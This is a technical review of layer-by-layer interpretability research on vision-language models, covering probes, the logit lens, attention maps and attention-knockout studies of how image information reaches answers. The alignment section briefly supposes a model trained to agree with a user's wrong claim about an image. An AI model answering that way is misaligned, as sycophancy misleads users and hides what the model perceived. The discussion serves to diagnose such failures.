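# Where vision-language models link words to images, and where their behaviour can be steered, layer by layer

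## The parts of a vision-language model and three ways a layer can matter

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about a chart, or follow an instruction that refers to a screenshot. Most of these models join two networks that engineers first trained separately, one on images and one on text. An image passes through dozens of processing steps, called layers, before the model produces the first word of its answer. Researchers want to know at which layers the model connects words to what the image shows, and at which layers, possibly different ones, someone can change the model's behaviour from inside.

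Suppose someone shows the model a photograph of a banana painted blue and asks, "What colour is this banana?" The image supports "blue", but the text on which the language network was trained supports "yellow". Researchers use the term "language prior" for the pull towards the answer that stored knowledge favours, regardless of what the image shows.

### From photograph to first word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that lets the language model draw on the encoder.

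The vision encoder cuts the photograph into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then runs the vectors through its own stack of layers, where the patches exchange information, so that the vector for a patch in the middle of the banana comes to reflect the peel and the table around it. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches p pixels wide, yields (H/p) × (W/p) vectors (*Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens*, 2026). A square photograph of 336 pixels a side, cut into 14-pixel patches, therefore yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

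The language model cannot use the image encoder's vectors directly, because they have the wrong length and its earlier training did not prepare it for them. A connector converts them, often using a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of about two matrix multiplications with a non-linear step between them. Some connectors also reduce the number of vectors. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, uses an MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one (Qwen, 2025). The connector outputs a sequence of image tokens, each a vector of the same length as those that represent pieces of text.

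The third part, the language backbone, receives everything as one sequence. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual order, in which the image tokens come before the question tokens. *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that in chat models the sequence can also include a system prompt that states the model's role, and tags that mark where the image ends or where the assistant's reply begins. The last token of the input is then usually one of these tags rather than "banana" or the question mark. This position matters because the model produces the first token of its answer from the vector there. After the final layer, the backbone multiplies that vector by an output matrix to give every word-piece in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities.

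If the model is about to reply "The banana is blue", its first token is "The", and the scores at the last position may contain little information about colour. Experimenters therefore prefer questions with one-word answers, where the first token identifies the answer.

### Inside a layer

Between input and output, each position in the sequence has a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate through it by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer of the backbone adds two things, one from its attention sublayer and one from its MLP sublayer. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, for position i and layer ℓ:

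h_i(ℓ) = h_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + f_i(ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, a is what attention adds and f is what the MLP adds. Because the update is a sum, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. This is one reason information can remain at a position long after the last layer that uses it.

The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. The attention sublayer moves information between positions through many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the position receiving information, and a key and a value vector at every position that could supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by one more matrix and adds the result to the receiving position's stream. Which positions a head reads from is therefore computed separately from what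 information it moves. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 36 layers with 32 heads each for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a total of 1,152 heads.

The text positions can therefore receive information about the image only through attention. The word "banana" enters the backbone as a vector from a lookup table, and that vector is the same whether the banana in the image is blue or missing. An MLP sublayer can transform the vector but cannot access other positions, so an attention head has to bring in any information about this particular banana. This makes attention the natural place to intervene when studying how information from the image reaches the answer.

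Information also flows only from earlier positions to later ones, because a mask prevents each position from attending to those after it. When the image comes first, the image tokens have the same vectors whether the user asks about the colour of the banana or the material of the table, so the model must select the relevant part of the picture at later positions. To answer the colour question, the last position can attend to the image tokens directly, or to the word "banana" after that word has picked up the colour at a lower layer. Both routes are available in every layer, and the architecture does not determine which one a trained model uses.

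### Other ways for the image to enter

*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) describes this insertion of image tokens into the text sequence as the dominant design. The older alternative, which Flamingo made popular, keeps the image out of the sequence and adds cross-attention layers to the backbone. In these layers, text positions supply the queries, the encoder's vectors supply the keys and values, and each text position adds the result to its own stream. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B is a more recent model of this kind. The design is attractive because inserted image tokens take up memory and computation in every layer, and a video produces many of them.

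The two designs pose different problems for layer-by-layer study. With inserted tokens, we can ask what the patch in the middle of the banana holds at layer 20, because every layer updates that patch's residual stream. In a plain cross-attention model, that question doesn't apply, because the encoder's vectors stay the same and each cross-attention layer only projects them afresh. Image information can also enter such a model only at its cross-attention layers, so where it enters depends partly on where the designers put them. A finding about image tokens in one design does not carry over to the other without new work.

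DeepStack, a newer variation on the dominant design, feeds image features into the backbone at its input and again at later layers. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of its encoder and adds them to the image positions at the first three backbone layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, count four such later inputs in the original DeepStack model and seven in Granite Vision. In the original model, the later inputs come from a higher-resolution view of the image. In DeepStack-style models, a change in the image tokens between layers 1 and 3 may therefore come from new input rather than from the backbone's computation.

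### Counting layers

Backbones differ in depth, so researchers compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 12 is 38% of the way up a 32-layer backbone but only 15% of the way up an 80-layer one. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that take text, sound and images, needed to intervene at matching places in backbones of 28, 32 and 36 layers. It matched layers 14, 16 and 18, the halfway point of each.

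Giving a layer's position as a fraction of depth is convenient but can mislead. Two models may do the same job at different fractions of their depth, and some design features do not scale with depth. Qwen3-VL adds its extra image features at three layers whether the backbone has 28 layers or 36, so this stage ends at 11% in one and 8% in the other. Papers also differ in whether they number layers from zero or one, so a difference of one layer between two papers may only reflect the numbering. Wang and colleagues start at zero, which makes layer 27 the last of 28.

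The word "early" can be even more misleading, because the vision encoder also has numbered layers, and a paper that mentions early layers may mean those of the encoder or the language backbone. *QwenVLConnector* (2026), which presents a medical chatbot, combines "early and late" features from its 32-block encoder, and both kinds are computed before the language backbone processes anything. An early encoder layer processes local details such as patches of colour and edges, whereas an early backbone layer receives the encoder's nearly complete representation of the whole scene. Elsewhere in this field, "layer" normally means a backbone layer, and careful authors say when it doesn't.

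### Grounding and steering

Visual grounding has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) traces to earlier work, it is the task of marking the image region that a phrase such as "the banana on the left" describes. Qwen's technical report uses the term similarly. Work on layers mostly needs the broad sense, in which grounding is the link between words and the image content they refer to, so that the answer depends on what the image shows. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025), on the translation of sign-language videos, distinguishes grounding the next token in the video from guessing it from language priors.

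An answer depends on the picture if a relevant change to the picture would change the answer. If the banana were green instead of yellow, a grounded answer would be "green". A correct answer alone is weak evidence of dependence, because a model could answer "yellow" for an ordinary banana without using the image. Training does not rule this out. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the standard objective rewards the right answer given an image and a question, and that a model can get much of that reward from the question alone.

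Behavioural steering means changing what a model does by altering its activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. The usual method adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at one or more layers. Steering can target almost any behaviour, such as attention to the image, whether the model refuses a request, or the emotional tone of a reply. It can succeed without improving grounding. For example, a vector that is meant to make the model answer "blue" for every photograph, and does so, is successful steering even though the answer no longer depends on the image.

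### Readable, used, controllable

The claim that layer 15 "handles colour" may mean three things, which differ in strength and in the evidence they need.

A layer can matter in three ways. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, and the banana is blue. Layer 15 may contain the information, so that an observer could work out the colour from the vectors there. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The model may also use the information at layer 15 to answer, so that if someone removed the colour there, or swapped in the colour from another photograph, the answer would get worse or change. Or layer 15 may be a good place to control the answer, because an edit there reliably moves it in a chosen direction.

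Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe the first two as the difference between what information is present and what is used. Presence is the weaker claim, and a probe may not establish even that. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for an object's position that was trained only on scenes where the target was a red mug, and so may have learned only to find the red mug. The same paper defines "steerability" as whether the model uses the signal for its decisions, which combines the second claim with the third. It seems better to keep them separate, because an edit can put information in a place where the model would never have had it.

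They can fall in very different ranges of layers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a 32-layer backbone the colour of the banana is readable at the image tokens from layer 5 to layer 30. Heads in layers 14 to 17 copy it to the word "banana", and heads in layers 20 to 22 copy it from there to the last position.

- Erase the colour from the image tokens at layer 12, and the answer falls back to "yellow". The information was readable there, and the model was going to use it.
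- Erase it from the image tokens at layer 25, and nothing happens. A probe still finds "blue" there just before the erasure, but the copy that counts has already left.
- Erase it at layer 12 from a single patch, and again nothing may happen, because the neighbouring patches hold the same colour. The model uses this information, yet an edit to one patch gives no control.
- Add a vector for "green" at the last position at layer 10. No colour from the photograph has reached that position yet, so there is nothing to read and nothing in use. The added vector may still ride up the residual stream to the output and turn the answer into "green".

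Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave like this, but the example shows that none of these results implies the others. A successful probe at layer 25 does not mean that layer 25 is a good place to steer, and a successful edit at layer 10 does not show that the model normally determines the colour there. A result should also specify a position as well as a layer, as each of the four cases does, because what is true of the image tokens at some layer may not hold for the last position at the same layer.

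### Why the location matters for alignment

Suppose the model is shown the blue banana and answers "yellow". The failure could be in perception, if the encoder or the connector lost the colour before it reached the backbone. It could be in the choice between sources, if the backbone had both the blue from the picture and the yellow from its stored knowledge, and the model answered from the stored knowledge. Or it could be in the trained response, for example if the user had written "I'm sure it's yellow" and training had taught the model to agree with users. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) makes a related distinction between faithful perception of the evidence and faithful use of it in reasoning.

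All three failures produce the same wrong answer, but they need different repairs. A better encoder, for example, won't help a model that already encodes the blue but gives the answer the user suggested. The failures also have different implications for how far the model can be trusted. If "blue" can be decoded from the activations of a model that answers "yellow", the first failure is unlikely to be the cause. Decoding can't distinguish the second from the third, which requires intervening on the model and checking how its answer changes.

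## Reading what each layer contains

In decoding, a researcher runs the model normally on a picture and a question, records the vectors at every layer, and then examines them, usually with linear probes, the logit lens or attention maps. These tools give evidence about what a layer contains or where its attention heads read from, but none can establish by itself that the model's answer depends on that information.

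### Linear probes

Suppose we want to know at which layers one can tell a blue banana from a yellow one. We run the model on a few thousand labelled photographs, save the residual stream at one layer, and train a linear classifier on the saved vectors h:

p(colour | h) = softmax(W h + b)

Training adjusts only W and b, while the model stays frozen. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Researchers keep the classifier linear because a large network might compute the colour itself, and its success would be little evidence of what the layer contains.

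The classifier takes one vector, but the picture may occupy 576 positions, so some vectors have to be pooled or left out. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), which studies questions about documents, trains four classifiers per layer, one each on the image tokens, the question's tokens, all tokens, and the last token alone. The choice of tokens can determine the result. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) averaged over the question positions and tried to identify the entity in the picture. Its probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that much of this field still relies on, but did well at every layer in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A probe on LLaVA's image tokens might find the entity much earlier, since the information has to be there before attention can carry it to the question.

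A probe's score is meaningful only on images that were used neither to train it nor to choose the layer. When 32 layers are compared, some layer will score well by luck. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, therefore used 60% of their examples to train the probes, 20% to choose the layer and 20% to report the score.

Another safeguard is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it again. With 4,096 numbers per vector and only a few hundred pictures, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training set, even a random one. The shuffled probe's accuracy on held-out pictures shows how well a probe can score without learning how the vectors relate to the labels. If 80% of the bananas are yellow, the shuffled probe can score 80% by always predicting yellow, so a score of 82% from the real probe is little evidence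 that the vectors encode colour.

A held-out score well above that baseline shows that a linear classifier can recover the property from the layer. A poor score is weaker evidence that the property is absent, because the layer may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, or the pooling may have averaged it away.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer ℓ and applies the model's own output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

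z(ℓ) = W_U · LN(h(ℓ)),  p(ℓ) = softmax(z(ℓ))

W_U is the output matrix and LN is the normalisation that the model applies after its last layer. At the last position, the result is the first word the model would favour if the later layers added nothing. Researchers also apply the lens to image tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reads the resulting probabilities as a description of the patch, such as "cat" or "bottle". This use is harder to justify, since the usual training objective rewards word predictions only at text positions.

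The top word is a crude summary, so several studies compare candidates instead. Mann and colleagues track a "truth margin", the correct answer's score minus that of its strongest competitor:

ΔM(ℓ) = z(ℓ)[correct] − max z(ℓ)[any other token]

On yes/no questions about objects, the margin in LLaVA-1.5 stayed flat from layer 0 to layer 16, began to widen around layer 21 and peaked at 9.2 in layer 31, the last. In PaliGemma, a smaller Google model with 18 layers, it peaked at layer 14. Comparing "blue" and "yellow" in the same way can locate the layer where the image begins to influence the answer more than the language prior does.

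*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) measures, for each image token on the banana, the share of competing colour words that rank below "blue". It then feeds the layer-by-layer scores to a small classifier. "Blue" only has to outrank colour words such as "red" and "yellow" for this to work, even if it isn't the top word out of tens of thousands.

The lens can show only what single tokens express. A relation such as "left of the plate" has no token of its own, so a layer could represent it well without it appearing among the top words.

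### Attention maps

An attention map shows the weights that a text position gives to the image tokens at one layer, usually averaged over the heads. Laid out on a grid of 24 × 24 patches, the weights form a coarse heatmap over the photograph.

Two kinds of measurement turn the heatmap into a number. The first is entropy, which measures how concentrated the attention is. If m_s is the share of attention on patch s, the entropy −Σ m_s log m_s is low when a few patches get most of the attention. The second measures whether the attention falls in the right place. *Don't Blink* (2026) scores each layer by how well its attention separates image tokens inside an annotated evidence region from those outside it. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a random token from inside the region gets more attention than a random one from outside, so 0.5 is chance level. Two Qwen models peaked in layers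 0 to 5, at about 0.75 to 0.77, while a GLM model peaked in layers 15 to 20.

An attention map shows where heads read from, but not what information they moved. Averaging the map over 32 heads can also hide a single informative one. By layer 20, a patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so what a head reads from a bright square on the heatmap may have originated elsewhere in the image.

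### Four stages in LLaVA-1.5

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) used linear probes to divide LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers into stages. They showed the model ImageNet photographs of dogs and asked the same question about each: "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." They kept the images for which the model answered yes, and trained a probe at every layer to predict the dog's breed from the vector at the last position. Because the question was the same for every image, its text gave the probe no clue to the breed.

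They then froze the probes and changed the question at test time. Some variants changed only the wording, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show". Another asked about a plane, which made the correct answer "no". Another kept the question but asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. The dog, and therefore the correct breed, stayed the same in every variant.

In layers 1 to 4, changes of wording hardly affected the probes, and Yu and Lee call this stage visual grounding. In layers 5 to 13, such changes strongly affected accuracy, and replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. They interpret this as the stage where the model joins the question's words with visual features. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded questions but stayed low for the plane question. With the 1-or-0 format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then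 declined, so they assign reasoning to those layers and answer formatting to the later layers. The boundaries are approximate, as they end the joining stage at layer 13 in one place and at layer 11 in another.

LLaVA-Next, which uses a different language model of similar design, gave similar curves. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, only the first layer's probes still worked after rewording. Sensitivity to wording lasted to layer 10, and the stretch that Yu and Lee call reasoning ran from layer 10 to layer 20.

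"Grounding" here means slightly more than that the breed is decodable. Breed information can reach the last position only through attention, so decoding it there also shows that attention moved it. But the model answers yes for both a beagle and a poodle, so its answer need not depend on the breed. The curves also don't link any particular word to any part of the image.

The middle stage is also ambiguous. When a probe trained on one wording fails on another, the vectors for each breed may still be fully distinct but have shifted so that the probe's boundaries no longer separate them correctly. Retraining the probes on the reworded questions would show whether the breed information is lost or has only shifted. Yu and Lee report no shuffled-label control. They also don't intervene on the model, which they present as an advantage because it makes probing portable and keeps compute low. Their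 stages are best taken as showing where the last position's vector responds to each change in the question.

Other studies use "grounding" to mean something else, so the layers they report differ. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) treats it as one of four visual functions, alongside recognising objects, counting them and reading text, and locates each at a different depth.

| Study | Model | What "grounding" refers to | Layers |
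|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Lee | LLaVA-1.5 | breed readable at the last position despite rewording | 1–4 of 32 |
| Yu and Lee | Qwen2-VL | the same | 1 of 28 |
| *Don't Blink* | two Qwen models | attention falls on the evidence region | 0–5 |
| *Don't Blink* | GLM | the same | 15–20 |
| *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | sensitivity of an object-grounding task | peak at 18 of 28 |

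### How much the image positions still contribute

A probe reads one set of positions at a time. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, wanted to know how the image positions and the question positions divide the relevant information between them, and how this changes with depth. They applied partial information decomposition to LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, which splits what two sources tell us about a target into four quantities:

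I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

V is the average vector over the image positions, L is the average over the question positions, and Y is the model's score for the correct answer. Redundant information (R) is available from either V or L. U_V is the information available only from V, and U_L is the information available only from L. Synergy (S) is the information that requires both, as when the question identifies which of two bananas is meant and the image shows their colours.

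They used six types of question from GQA, a benchmark about everyday photographs, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. Vision-unique information was highest at layers 0 and 1 and then declined. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. At the final layer of LLaVA-1.5, language-unique information made up about 82% of the total and vision-unique information about 6%. In LLaVA-1.6, the language share was 81%. The shares varied by task. When the model had to choose an object's category, the language share was only 48%, and redundancy was 24%. The abstract gives synergy as below 2%, but the averages in the results come to about 6%.

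The model may still rely on the image in the late layers even when vision's measured share is small, because "language" here means whatever the question's positions hold. If heads in the middle layers copy "blue" to the word "banana", the colour counts as language in a late measurement because it is at a question position. If the image tokens also keep the colour, it counts as redundant. Vision-unique information falls in both cases, although the answer still came from the picture. We would therefore expect a small late share for vision if the model had re-encoded the image content at the text positions, which is what Wu and colleagues conclude happened.

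To test it, they blocked all attention from the question positions to the image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, because visual evidence would stay in the image positions. All three rose for two of the six question types. For spatial relations, vision-unique information rose by 18%, synergy by 26% and the total by 9%. For the two types with the most redundancy, synergy and the total fell slightly. For comparisons of attributes, vision-unique information fell by 86%, from an already tiny value.

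The language-unique figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. With that route cut in every layer, the question positions receive nothing from the image, so the language-unique information should have fallen sharply if it were mostly re-encoded image content. Instead, it rose by up to 9.5% for three question types and fell by at most 3.3% for the others. Wu and colleagues attribute the rises to compensation. A simpler possibility is that much of the 82% comes from the wording of the questions, which also affects how highly the model scores the right answer. The architecture still makes re-encoding plausible, but the 82% does not measure it.

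The estimates are also rough. Wu and colleagues compress the vectors, transform them towards a Gaussian distribution and define redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions. Under that definition, one of the two unique quantities should always be zero. Both are positive for five of the six question types, so the published figures must involve a step missing from the formulas. Other definitions exist, and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the four quantities by optimisation. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and trust the trends more.

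### Can attention or hidden states predict a correct answer?

A heatmap that sits neatly on the right object is little reason to trust an answer more. Mann and colleagues tested whether attention predicts correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Over 3,090 examples, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate attention clusters and −0.012 with entropy. Classifiers trained on a set of attention features did little better than chance, at 52 to 55%. A larger network that received LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, so attention does contain some information about correctness, but a person could not see it in a heatmap.

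Probes on the hidden states did much better on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. At the best layer, they separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. The model's own confidence gave 0.53 to 0.55. Asking the model each question ten times and measuring how well its answers agreed gave about 0.8, but took ten times as much computation.

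The ranking of hidden states above attention sharpness seems fairly safe, but the 0.95 deserves replication. On two broader benchmarks, output confidence sometimes beat the probe: for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL on VQAv2, and for PaliGemma on TextVQA. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), lists identical probe scores on POPE and on a set of 90 open-ended questions for all three models, which looks like an error. In another comparison, it reports a score of only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last hidden state.

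Both papers attribute the weakness of attention maps to a pattern they call early locking. In LLaVA, attention to the image sharpens abruptly at layer 2, where its entropy drops by about 2.5. It then barely changes for some 28 layers and spreads out again at the last layer. The image tokens' vectors also change little through the middle layers. On this account, the heatmap at layer 25 mostly preserves a selection made at layer 2. PaliGemma does not show this locking, and its attention entropy declines steadily. In Qwen2-VL, attention sharpens again at layers 17 and 25.

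Image information may still move after layer 2 even though the attention map locks early. Each layer's heads compute their own value vectors, so the same attention pattern can carry different content at each layer. A map averaged over heads may also be sharp because many heads attend to a few patches unrelated to the question.

### Where the readings mislead

A probe can succeed on information that the model leaves unused. Veikherman and colleagues measured how often this happens, with questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. Among the questions that LLaVA-1.6 got wrong, their probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL the figure was 70.0%. Because the probe itself makes mistakes, they also ran it on altered images, with the object blurred to weaken the evidence or highlighted to strengthen it. If μ is the true share of errors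 in which the evidence was present, and the altered images give conservative estimates of the probe's error rates, then

1 − P(not found) / P(not found, blurred) ≤ μ ≤ P(found) / P(found, highlighted)

The lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. Unlike the model, the probe was given an annotated box showing where the object was. Still, when Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. The layer at which evidence became readable varied with the model and the attribute.

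Ablation results are a reason for similar caution about the individual units that a probe relies on. When Mann and colleagues zeroed the five units that mattered most to their LLaVA probe, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on 200 questions, or four answers. Removing the top ten lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in PaliGemma and not at all in Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues also found that the best layer for a probe need not be the best layer for steering.

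The logit lens is particularly weak in early layers because its output matrix fits the vectors that the last layer produces, and earlier layers may express the same content in other directions. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens with vectors that the language model computes for words in real captions, taken from several depths. Across 15 models, a GPT-5 judge found 68% of image tokens interpretable this way, against 24% with the logit lens. The criterion was generous for both methods, as only one word in five had to fit. Image tokens in the first layers most resembled text vectors from about layers 8 to 16, which the output matrix decodes poorly. The same problem may partly explain why LLaVA's truth margin is flat up to layer 16, since a probe in the companion paper by Mann and colleagues predicted correctness with 82% accuracy at layer 17, before the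 margin had begun to separate.

The lens can also miss image content in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens at layers 26 to 28 returned commas, "a" and "in" for image patches. After a direction common to text was removed, it returned "bench" and "refrigerator" for the same patches.

A common mistake in reading attention maps is to assume that the patches with the most weight have the most effect on the answer. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the contents of those patches do matter. Showing that the map identifies the important patches would also require masking a random 30% for comparison. Even attention in the right place doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Mann and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog wearing a collar, where PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight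 cluster but the model still answered that there was no collar. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that patches with no weight have no effect. When the last position takes "blue" from the word "banana", its attention map over the photograph shows no weight on the fruit.

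## Blocking the route from image to answer

Researchers can find out how the colour of the banana gets from the photograph to the answer by blocking one path and checking whether the answer changes. Only attention moves information between positions, so they block a path by preventing some positions from attending to others. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this technique, called attention knockout, in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to LLaVA models a year later.

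### Attention knockout, step by step

The experimenter first picks a source set S, the positions that would supply the information, and a target set T, the positions that would receive it. To test whether information about the colour moves from the photograph to the question's words, the experimenter uses the image tokens as S and the question tokens as T. To test the final step, the experimenter uses the last position alone as T and either the question tokens or the image tokens as S.

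Every attention head computes its weights as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K hold the query and key vectors, d is the length of each vector, and M is the mask. A mask entry of −∞ makes the corresponding weight exactly zero. M already contains −∞ for later positions, and the knockout adds more such entries:

M[t, s] = −∞ if s comes after t, or if t is in T and s is in S

Zhang and colleagues applied the block in a window of nine layers around a chosen layer, then repeated the experiment for every layer to get a curve. They used only questions that the model answered correctly, and scored each block by the relative change in the probability of the answer word, from p₁ before to p₂ after:

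change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

Here is an example with invented numbers. A 32-layer model sees the blue banana and gives "blue" a probability of 0.80. The experimenter blocks one route at a time, in one window at a time, and records the new probability:

| Blocked route | Layers 0–8 | Layers 8–16 | Layers 16–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0.76 (−5%) | 0.52 (−35%) | 0.80 (0%) |
| Question to last position | 0.80 (0%) | 0.76 (−5%) | 0.44 (−45%) |
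| Image to last position | 0.80 (0%) | 0.80 (0%) | 0.78 (−2.5%) |

This pattern would suggest that information about the colour moves into the question's words in layers 8 to 16 and then to the last position in layers 16 to 24. But "blue" could still be the model's top word in every cell, even at 0.44. Accuracy, the other common score, might then not drop, so results scored differently are hard to compare.

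### Layer skipping

During a knockout, the image tokens still exchange information with each other and pass through the MLPs. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) used a second test, layer skipping, that stops this too. Between two chosen layers, they apply the knockout and leave the image tokens unchanged. If they skip from layer 4 to layer 8, for example, layer 8 receives the patch vectors as they were at layer 4.

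Comparing the two tests separates the processing of the image from its transfer to the text. If performance holds up under the knockout in some range of layers but drops under the skip, the model is probably processing the image in those layers and not transferring the results to the text until later.

### Two accounts from 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models on six question types from GQA, with about 920 examples of each. Their main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. When they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, the answer's probability dropped at two depths. The first drop was in layers 0 to 4 and averaged about 60%. The second was around layer 10 and averaged about 21% for four of the question types and less for the other two.

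They then divided the image tokens into those that overlapped the objects in the question and the rest. Blocking the rest produced most of the first drop, and blocking the object tokens produced most of the second. On this account, the question's tokens first receive information about the whole scene and then about the details of the relevant objects. The last position gathers the combined information from the question in the middle layers, where blocking it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% on questions that offered two attributes to choose from. Blocking it from attending to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on questions about where an object was.

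The first of the two stages is less certain than the rest, because the early drop was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Another test supports the claim that the model has finished using the image by the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues deleted the image tokens from the last 20 layers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, and accuracy held while inference time fell by about 40%.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found a more direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They took 100 photographs with questions such as "What is on the bed?" and began the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object. They then blocked the last position from attending to the object's patches and the patches next to them. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 10 made no difference. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance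 to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. They conclude that the model extracts the object's identity from the object's own image tokens in the middle-to-late layers.

Blocking the rest of the photograph had its largest effect in layers 1 to 10, where performance fell to 88%. The researchers interpret this as the model processing context from the wider image first. With only 100 photographs, though, a difference of a few percentage points comes from a few answers. They also tested an earlier proposal that LLaVA summarises the picture in the last row of image tokens before using it. Blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image had no effect on performance.

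### The route depends on the task

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue that both routes exist and that the task largely determines which one a model uses. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B three tasks: name an object (recognition), say where an object is in the picture (localisation), and say where it is relative to another object (relations). Each task used both synthetic images of coloured shapes on a white background and more natural images.

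A knockout shows whether a model can manage without a route, which is a different matter from whether it normally uses that route. Salazar and colleagues therefore added a test that blocks nothing. They paired two pictures that gave different answers to the same question, ran the model on the first, and replaced the question tokens' vectors at every layer with those from the second. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens supported the other, so the model's reply showed which it relied on. They also ran knockouts at all layers and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

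| Task and images | Replies that followed the question tokens | Image to last blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Localisation, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
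| Relations, natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |

Recognition used the direct route from the image tokens to the last position, while relations used the indirect route through the question tokens. Localisation used the direct route for a single shape and the indirect route for natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that when a picture contains several objects, the model may have to find the object mentioned in the question before it can give its location. The pattern held in Qwen3-VL models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, although the recognition results for natural images come from only 56 to 73 pairs per model.

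When the prompt listed the permitted answers, recognition shifted towards the indirect route. Rewording the question without listing answers did not change the route for any task.

This may explain part of the disagreement between the two 2024 studies. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Neo and colleagues asked open questions about a single object. Zhang and colleagues saw direct flow for only one question type, which was also open and asked where in the picture an object was.

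The first column shows that Qwen3-VL relies almost entirely on the direct route for recognition. Blocking that route did not reduce its accuracy because another can take over, so the knockout columns alone would have been misleading. To check that the question tokens could supply the answer, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question tokens' vectors from a normal run. Among the examples it had originally got right, the model still named every shape and 81.9% of the natural objects. In normal use, the question tokens therefore hold enough information to identify the object, even though the model takes its answer from the image tokens.

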